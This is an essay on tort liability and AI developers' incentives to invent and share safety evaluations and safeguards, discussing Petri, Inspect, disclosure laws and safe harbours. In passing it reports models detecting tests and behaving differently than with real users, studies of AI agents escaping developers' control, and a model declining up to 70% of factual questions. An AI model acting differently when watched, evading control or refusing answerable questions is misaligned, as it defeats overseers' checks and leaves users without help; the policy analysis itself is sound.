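Courts can make causation easier for plaintiffs to prove. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that when conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. But this rule helps only after the plaintiff has proved negligence, which still requires showing that a careful developer would have used the technique.

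Courts are therefore more likely to ask whether a developer did any serious safety training than whether it used the best method available. A company that publishes a better alignment technique runs little risk that a court will soon require it, so negligence may discourage sharing less than the standard-raising argument predicts. But rivals can also ignore the technique with little fear of being sued, so negligence may give them less reason to adopt it.

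## Safety evaluations and tools shared between AI developers

A court would struggle to decide which training method a careful AI developer should have used, but it could more easily decide whether the developer tested its model. Governments and AI companies now give away software for running these tests, and some give away safeguards too. A developer has little excuse for ignoring a free test, so sharing one may raise the standard of care for the whole industry. Developers also have a separate reason to be wary of testing, because it leaves a record of a model's flaws.

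### What governments and developers give away

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a set of tools for building and running evaluations. Each evaluation combines a list of questions or tasks, the steps a model follows to answer them, and a way of scoring the result. In one example from AISI's *Inspect*, the model reads a short story in which somebody moves an object after another character has left, then says where a character will look for it. An AI model marks the answer. The same test can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other developers. The licence lets anybody copy, change or sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*.

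AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, its software for evaluating AI models, and that a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, dropped its own software for Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organisation praised AISI's programmers, who often added a feature the morning after a request. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the leading developers' models, built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI does not sell AI models, so it loses nothing if courts come to expect every developer to use its software.

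In October 2025 Anthropic, which sells models, released Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour that nobody has thought to write a specific test question about. One AI model, the auditor, puts the model under test through simulated situations. Another, the judge, scores the transcripts for problems such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hoped that other companies would then trust the results as neutral.

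*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two AI models that OpenAI has given away for anyone to use or modify. The models check whether a message breaks a written policy they are given, and show their reasoning. A video game forum, for example, could use them to find posts about cheating. Discord and several other organisations tested early versions, and ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, set up a community for users. This suggests interest in the models but does not show how many services rely on them.

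Other exchanges are open only to the companies involved. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Before Petri was released, researchers also used it in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

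Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. Members keep most of this information among themselves, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much they share. Petri is available for anyone to download, but a plaintiff's lawyer would probably need a court order to learn what one member had warned another about.

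### How free is a free test?

These tools are free to download, but running them costs money. Petri needs an auditor model and a judge model as well as the model being tested, and a person has to read the results. OpenAI warns that its open safeguard models can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its computing to a similar internal tool. An evaluation usually costs less than a safeguard because a developer can run it before releasing a model, whereas a safeguard has to check messages for as long as people use the model.

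AISI has further reduced the cost of testing by publishing a guide to the infrastructure that tests need, such as secure environments for running untrusted code. Teams used to build much of this from scratch. For a large developer, running a standard evaluation must now cost very little compared with training a model.

A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, so the burden in the Hand formula should include the cost of acting. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that would cause $30 million in harm and cost $2 million to fix. On average, testing and fixing cost $300,000 and prevent $3 million in harm, so the formula requires the test.

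Now suppose nobody knows how to fix the flaw, and the only remedy is to keep the model off the market, which would cost $50 million. Under the formula, a developer that found the flaw could reasonably release the model anyway. Testing would not have prevented the injury, so a plaintiff would have trouble proving that skipping the test caused it. A free evaluation therefore puts the most legal pressure on developers when a cheap remedy already exists.

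Weil expects courts to hold AI developers only to well-established safety practices. A shared test could become one if governments, nonprofits and rival developers all use it. Courts might therefore require developers to run that test, even if they were too cautious to require a new filter or training method.

A shared test also lets a court compare developers. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models when it released the tool, starting from the same 111 instructions. If a defendant's model did much worse than competitors' models on a test like this, a plaintiff could argue that safer behaviour was feasible, and would not have to prove which training technique produced it. This would partly solve the problem that makes alignment techniques poor benchmarks.

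A defendant could still challenge the comparison. The scores depend on the AI models that act as auditor and judge, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model can often detect a test from its artificial details. The model may then behave differently than it would with real users. The third version of Petri has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that a model runs with in actual use. A court would therefore have to check that both models were tested with the same version of Petri under similar conditions.

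Courts may also compare a company's precautions with the safeguards that other developers share. In March 2026 OpenAI published free policies for protecting teenagers, written for use with its safeguard models and covering six subjects, including sexual content and dangerous challenges. An official at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop them, said in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that the policies "help set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". A lawyer could quote that phrase against a chatbot company that had done nothing to protect teenagers. But OpenAI called the policies a starting point and encouraged developers to adapt them, which would help a company that had chosen different protections.

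OpenAI risks little by setting this minimum standard, because it says its own safeguards go further. Like the tugboat line that already supplied radios, it would have no new expense if courts required other developers to meet the standard. Smaller developers with weaker protections would bear the expense, although the free policies also make it cheaper for them to improve.

### Evidence about the user's own model

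Unlike a filter, which can block a dangerous answer even if nobody keeps a record of it, an evaluation is useful only because it produces a record, and that record may be unflattering. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered Anthropic's assessment of the risks of using AI to automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If those models had later caused serious harm, plaintiffs would have wanted to show that finding to a jury.

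Ramakrishnan argues that companies are already reluctant to investigate risks, because bad results can damage their reputation and invite scrutiny, and that liability makes them more reluctant. He expects the problem to be worse in AI than in most industries. Regulators push makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and disclose the dangers, but he finds no comparable regime for AI, though some states now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The public also depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks.

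Fear of creating evidence may even affect how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs its model on its own servers with one that lets anybody download it. The first can keep logs, which might be evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. Victims would find it much harder to trace an attack to a downloaded model, so a company worried about evidence has a reason to choose the type of release that is easier to misuse. The risk that a jury will call this choice careless is a reason against it under negligence, but not under strict liability, where carelessness would not matter.

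This fear of evidence differs from the fear of a stricter standard. A developer that has invented a better evaluation can publish the software, run the test on its own models, or do both.

| What the developer does | Could it raise the standard for everyone? | Does it create evidence about the developer's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the test but does not run it | Yes | No |
| Runs the test but keeps it secret | Only if the test becomes known | Yes |
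| Publishes the test and runs it | Yes | Yes |
| Does neither | No | No |

A developer that feared only a stricter standard of care would use a new safety test secretly. If it feared only that the results could become evidence against it, it could publish the test without running it on its own models, although a plaintiff might ask why it hadn't used its own test. Anthropic published its testing tool Petri and uses it on its own models, so neither fear was strong enough to stop it.

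Sharing tests also makes it less useful, as a legal strategy, for a developer to avoid looking for flaws in its models, because a rival, a government or an expert witness can still test the public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models on August 27, 2025, the day after the Raines sued OpenAI. The models Anthropic had tested included GPT-4o, which Adam Raine had used. A plaintiff's expert could do similar work without OpenAI's help if the model was still available.

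A developer that has not tested its model can still deny that it *knew* of a danger, which may protect it from punitive damages. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company uses only internally. So shared tools weaken the incentive to avoid investigation more for products already on sale than for experimental systems that only the developer can examine.

Ramakrishnan also describes an argument for negligence based on the information that lawsuits uncover. Because plaintiffs have to prove fault, they have more reason to investigate a company's precautions and internal debates than they would under strict liability. He cites empirical research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. But these discoveries usually come after somebody gets hurt, while a developer's own test could reveal the danger beforehand.

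### Why developers keep things secret

No AI developer is publicly known to have withheld a safety method because it feared liability. Ramakrishnan bases his argument about investigation on companies' incentives and on lawsuits over toxic substances, and he gives no example of an AI company that suppressed a test or technique. Companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential, so a developer could have done this without the public knowing. But the claim that liability makes AI developers hide safety methods remains a prediction, without the kind of memos and testimony that exist for Liggett's cigarette.

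Developers have other good reasons for secrecy. A safety technique may have commercial value, especially if it makes a model more reliable or lets a company sell a more powerful one. But OpenAI's release of its open safeguard models suggests that commercial value doesn't always prevent sharing. The models are versions of an internal tool and performed about as well as the original on two public tests, though OpenAI kept some of its detailed policies private.

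Companies may also keep details of their safety tools private for security reasons. Attackers may find it easier to get around a filter if they know exactly how it works, which is why Anthropic withheld some details of its first weapons filters. Publishing an evaluation's questions can also make it less useful, because a developer could train a model to pass the evaluation without making the model any safer. A company may therefore share the software for running tests but keep its best questions private.

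Companies also worry about helping their rivals advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

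Earlier in 2026, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Jurors would probably be more alarmed by evidence of AI agents escaping control than by evidence of fast research, so if fear of lawsuits had determined what the companies hid, they should have hidden more in the earlier study. The companies seem instead to have decided what to hide based on its value to competitors, although two studies with different participants are weak evidence.

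Anthropic's reason for keeping research methods from rivals is that it may slow a dangerous race, but doing so also protects the company's lead. Changing the liability rule would do little about either motive, so some safety knowledge would stay secret even if the rule rewarded inventors perfectly.

### When sharing slows safety down

More sharing between competitors is not always better. In 1955 General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors agreed to let one another use, royalty-free, their patents on equipment for reducing air pollution from cars, which could have helped the technology spread. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four companies and their trade association, alleging that the agreement was part of a conspiracy to delay the technology.

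According to the government, the companies had agreed that none would try to gain an advantage by introducing the equipment first. Outside California, they had allegedly postponed a device that captures fumes from the engine's crankcase until the 1963 models, although at least some were willing to fit it a year earlier. They had also allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from other manufacturers, which triggered a requirement for controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

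The companies settled the case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, in October 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They agreed not to conspire to delay pollution controls, not to exchange confidential research on them, and to license their pooled patents free of charge to anyone who asked. The government evidently accepted free access to patents but objected to competitors promising to act together.

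The alleged conspiracy is consistent with the weak incentive to adopt a costly precaution that mostly protects strangers. Free sharing also meant that an inventor could not earn royalties from its rivals. An agreement to wait removed the remaining pressure to act, which came from the risk that one company would move first and show regulators what was possible. The suppliers that ended the delay did not sell cars, much as Gass had no sales of cheap saws to protect when he challenged the manufacturers he accused of a boycott.

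American competition law leaves AI developers considerable room to cooperate. Since 1984 a statute has required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition before finding it illegal. Companies that notify the government of a research venture can also limit their liability to ordinary rather than triple damages. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause legal trouble, and the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about weaknesses and attackers seem similar. Releasing a tool such as Petri publicly carries even less legal risk, because it commits no competitor to anything.

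An agreement to delay products is much riskier than sharing safety evaluations and tools. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported an antitrust suit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers.

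AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

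Antitrust specialists mostly think that safety work can go ahead without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the law lets agencies excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer, citing a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against an engineers' association that had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The panel favoured existing procedures that let companies ask the government about a plan before carrying it out. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave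 more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own safety standards body. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its model is FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

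Courts would probably treat the new body's standards as evidence of custom. Without a shared insurer like the one that rewarded anaesthetists for strict rules, AI developers may be tempted to set a lenient standard that protects them all in court, or one that they can meet more cheaply than smaller competitors. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt a precaution. But if the leading developers all adopted precautions on the same schedule, a plaintiff could not point to an early adopter.

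## Legal rules meant to reward safety innovation

A developer whose safety precautions match its industry's faces little risk of negligence liability, and it often gains little by improving on them. Legal scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to change this. An inventor must decide whether to do the research, whether to use the result and whether to share it, and most of the proposals affect only one of these decisions. Some improve one decision but worsen another.

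### Strict liability

The most direct remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause even when they have been careful. Weil argues that this would affect choices that courts rarely examine, such as how a developer designs a whole system and how much it spends on alignment research. Nobody would have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because damages would depend on the harm that occurred. He thinks this liability matters most when the injured people are not customers, since they cannot punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere.

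Weil helped design a narrow version of this rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers would have a reason to research new precautions, because they would pay even for harm that no known precaution would have prevented.

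Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability works badly when the harm would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show totals calculated from his figures by adding each programme's cost to the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for a strictly liable developer | Total for society |
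|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer stops at the basic one because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive, since it may escape liability altogether by taking more care. His figures support this only if courts don't require too much care. If jurors would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because it would cost $50 million, compared with $60 million for the basic one. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme. The developer would then have to spend $200 million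 to avoid liability, so it would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

The example also concerns programmes that already exist. If researchers could halve the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% at no extra running cost, a strictly liable developer would save $25 million, a fortieth of the $1 billion gain to society. Under negligence, a developer that already met the standard would save nothing. Insolvency therefore shrinks the reward for research under strict liability, but not below the reward under negligence. Strict liability would not reward this developer for research that made a catastrophe smaller instead of less likely. Cutting the damage from $200 billion to $100 billion would save it nothing, because either amount would ruin it.

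Strict liability can also make a developer more afraid of creating evidence against itself. Suppose a model causes harm of 100, and detailed logs would raise the share that victims can trace to it from 10% to 50%. Keeping the logs would cost the developer 40 under strict liability, but only 10 under negligence if juries would find it careless in a quarter of cases. Ramakrishnan notes that legislators could reduce the fear of evidence by abolishing punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, but he thinks this would do more harm than good, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care. Strict liability may thus encourage a developer to look for ways to fix safety problems but discourage it from recording those problems.

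His broadest objection is that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer. A model that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the damage from attacks and earn only part of the value of the defence. It might therefore withhold a model that does more good than harm. Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but they would have to decide which ones qualify. Running a cyberattack on a power grid without human help might count, but finding weaknesses in complicated code is harder to classify.

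Ramakrishnan would instead let jurors infer negligence when a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide or by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The victim would not need an expert to identify the missing precaution, and a judge might require the developer to prove that it had been careful. He accepts that this would bring negligence closer to strict liability. In the factory example, the rule would make a careful firm pay for a larger share of the harm that remains despite its precautions, so more inventions would be worthwhile. But the developer could still avoid liability by persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care, so part of the disincentive would remain.

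### Adjusting the standard of care

Parchomovsky and Stein would keep the negligence standard but change it to favor innovators, perhaps by excluding evidence of custom. The doctor in their example could then defend her new method by its lower injury rate, and her colleagues could no longer defend the old one by saying everybody uses it. Henderson objects that innovators may need evidence of custom themselves. A judge could largely meet this objection by admitting evidence of how often each method injures people but not of how many doctors use it.

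This reform would encourage firms to replace existing precautions with safer ones, but it could hurt a firm that invents an expensive additional precaution. The factory in the worked example could no longer point out that no other factory used its better precaution, so courts would probably require that precaution sooner. The reform would therefore protect the doctor but expose the factory to a stricter standard.

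A court may be able to see which technology a firm uses but not what it would have cost the firm to adopt another, so applying the ordinary negligence test is not enough to get every firm to make the right choice. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni show that courts should correct for this by biasing the standard upwards or downwards, depending on whether the new technology lowers or raises expected harm.

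In the factory example, suppose that extra guards for the old precaution would cost 9 and prevent harm of 8. The Hand formula would not require them. If a court with such a bias required them anyway, a factory that kept the old precaution would pay at least 13, with 5 going to the precaution and 8 to damages for the harm the guards would have prevented. The better precaution costs 12, so the factory would switch. A factory with a much higher switching cost would keep the old precaution and pay the damages. The court would not need to know either factory's costs.

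The opposite problem arises when careful firms are too eager to adopt a cheaper but more dangerous technology. Setting a slightly lower standard of care for firms that keep the safer technology would make them less likely to switch.

If a court demands more of firms that use the old technology, they adopt the new one faster, but this does not reward the inventor, whose cost still rises from 5 to 12. If the invention prompted the court to raise its demands, the inventor would have been better off not inventing the technology. A court could reward the inventor by being lenient to firms that adopt the new technology, but only if the leniency brought the inventor's total cost below the original 5.

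In an earlier version of the paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni add that courts should judge firms mainly by how safe they are, and less by how much they spend on precautions. They reason that whoever pays for an innovation would then keep its benefit. For AI, a court might ask how often attackers can get instructions for making weapons from a model, and let the developer choose between filters, training and other methods. The court would then not have to decide which alignment technique a careful developer should have used.

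However, a firm benefits under a limit on harm only by finding a cheaper way to meet it. A factory allowed to cause harm of 20 gains nothing by discovering how to reduce the harm to 4, and if the court then lowers the limit to 4, the discovery again leaves the factory worse off. The limit also has to be measurable. A court can count successful attacks in a test, but it may learn little from the result about a catastrophe that has never happened.

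### A research subsidy with two standards

To reward inventors whose techniques others copy for free, Endres and colleagues combine liability with a research subsidy. In their model of two firms, firm *i* has the technology

T_i = r_i + αr_j

Here r_i is the firm's own research, r_j is the other firm's, and α is the fraction of the other firm's research that it can use. A strictly liable firm considers only what research is worth to itself, so the subsidy for each unit of research should equal α times the value of one more unit of technology to the other firm. If α is 0.5 and a unit of technology is worth 10 to each firm, a unit of research is worth 15 to society but only 10 to the firm that does it, so the subsidy should be 5.

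When the government knows each firm's research costs, the right subsidies lead to the best outcome under either strict liability or negligence. The firm with lower research costs should do more research and receive a higher subsidy, because the other firm has worse technology and gains more from each improvement. If the government cannot tell which firm has lower costs, it has to offer both the same subsidy, and strict liability then does not lead to the best outcome.

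Endres and colleagues address the problem with a rule they call double negligence. A firm avoids paying damages only if it both keeps its pollution within a limit and reaches a specified level of technology. Firms with different research costs may respond differently, so the rule can sort them even if the government doesn't know those costs. Of the uniform rules they compare, only double negligence can produce the best possible levels of both research and pollution, and only under certain conditions.

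The proposal targets research, and the formula implies that governments should pay more for research that other firms can readily use. This would suit a published safeguard such as Anthropic's filters. But the government would have to specify a level of technology in advance, which it could hardly do for an alignment technique that nobody has invented. Requiring today's best technique would speed its adoption but would not establish how far developers should take their research.

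### Penalties for lacking a rival's precaution

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators consider a harsher rule for developers that tortiously cause a catastrophe. The rule would apply if the developer lacked a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. The developer would owe penalties or damages beyond full compensation, and its officers and directors would be personally liable. Personal liability matters because a bankrupt company can't pay a penalty. The officers and directors couldn't pay for the whole catastrophe either, but they would have their own money at stake.

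Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to adopt a competitor's precaution. If courts tripled the damages in the factory example, a competitor that kept the old precaution would pay 5 plus three times 16, or 53, instead of 21. If the inventor had patented the better precaution, the most that competitor would pay for a licence would rise from 9 to 41. Competitors would also have to adopt the better precaution if it cost them 25, even though the Hand formula would excuse them from doing so. A powerful inventor could use the penalty to charge rivals high fees or burden them with a precaution that isn't worth its cost to them.

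The effect on publication depends on whether the inventor wants to use its own technique. A developer that already uses it cannot face the penalty for lacking it, and gains an advantage if plaintiffs learn that it works. It therefore has a reason to publicise the technique, though not necessarily the cheapest way of applying it. A developer that would rather not use its invention has a reason to keep it secret, because a competitor might adopt the published technique and expose the inventor to the penalty.

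Legislators could improve the rule by limiting it to precautions that a developer had published in enough detail to copy, or had offered to license on fair terms. An inventor that wanted to put pressure on its rivals would then have to help them comply. This change would not persuade the reluctant inventor to publish. It also would not remove the danger, illustrated by the table saw dispute, that competitors will agree that none of them will adopt a precaution first. They would have even more to gain from such an agreement under this rule, because the penalty applies only if some comparable developer has adopted the precaution.

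Ramakrishnan's other suggestions address developers' fear that investigating risks will produce evidence against them. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had failed to disclose the incident or take reasonable steps to discover it, or if it had not hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. But these damages apply only if the victim wins, which is harder when the developer never looked for evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome developers' reluctance to investigate. He wants the law to require investigation before anyone gets hurt and to give outsiders the power to check it.

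### Disclosure laws and safe harbours

American states have begun to require some disclosure. The main laws and one unsuccessful bill leave developers free to withhold different things.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What becomes public | What a developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework | Inventions it does not use, and technical details of those it does |
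| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and reports on models | The same, and its incident reports go only to the state |
| California's SB 813 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Auditors' standards and methods | Whether a model has had an audit, and the results |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Back in a Senate committee since May | A safety protocol and a report, if the developer wants protection | Both, if it gives up the protection |

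SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they take account of official standards and industry best practices, according to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while letting government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions from an earlier version after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

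Developers' frameworks could help raise the standard of care, because a plaintiff's lawyer can compare them to see which company uses a precaution that another lacks. But a company must do what its framework says, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. A framework can also mention that a company filters requests for weapons without explaining how to build a cheap filter, so other companies are more likely to learn from the law that a safeguard exists than how to copy it.

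New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish a framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers have less to fear from reporting because a victim's lawyer cannot simply request the report from the state, but the exemption also keeps competitors from learning what went wrong. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can easily afford such fines, so the law may rely more on their concern for their reputations.

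SB 813 began as a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gave developers immunity for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. According to Plural Policy, legislators later weakened the immunity to a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

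Immunity would have removed the inventor's fear of a stricter standard. A certified factory that discovered a better precaution but kept using the old one would have continued to pay 5, at least until the certifier changed its requirements. It could have published the discovery without losing 7. But it would have gained nothing from using the better precaution, and its certified competitors could have ignored it. Such a safe harbour encourages firms to share better precautions by weakening their incentive to adopt them, and it leaves research as poorly rewarded as before. The presumption would have protected an inventor less, because a victim could have tried to rebut it by showing that the developer knew of something better.

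Neither version became law. By January 2026 the main provisions no longer included the presumption, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) quoted a technology trade group's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on September 9, 2026. The law requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one. If a victim sues a developer, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

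An audit may therefore help a developer show that it was careful, but it guarantees nothing. The approved organisations must report their methods to the state every year, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but they need not publish their findings about particular models. This arrangement could help spread better evaluations without exposing the flaws of the companies that use them. The law also sets up working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives developers another way to share what they know.

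California took nearly the opposite approach to chatbots for children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the same month, requires independent child-safety audits and lets children sue over violations that cause them actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A chatbot company therefore cannot decline an audit to avoid creating evidence, as it could under SB 813.

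Illinois's SB 3444 is closer to the original idea of a safe harbour. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). A developer that met these conditions could invent and publish a better precaution without fearing that it would be held liable for carelessly failing to use it. But it would also pay nothing for a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness, so it would have less reason than under negligence to adopt even well-known precautions.
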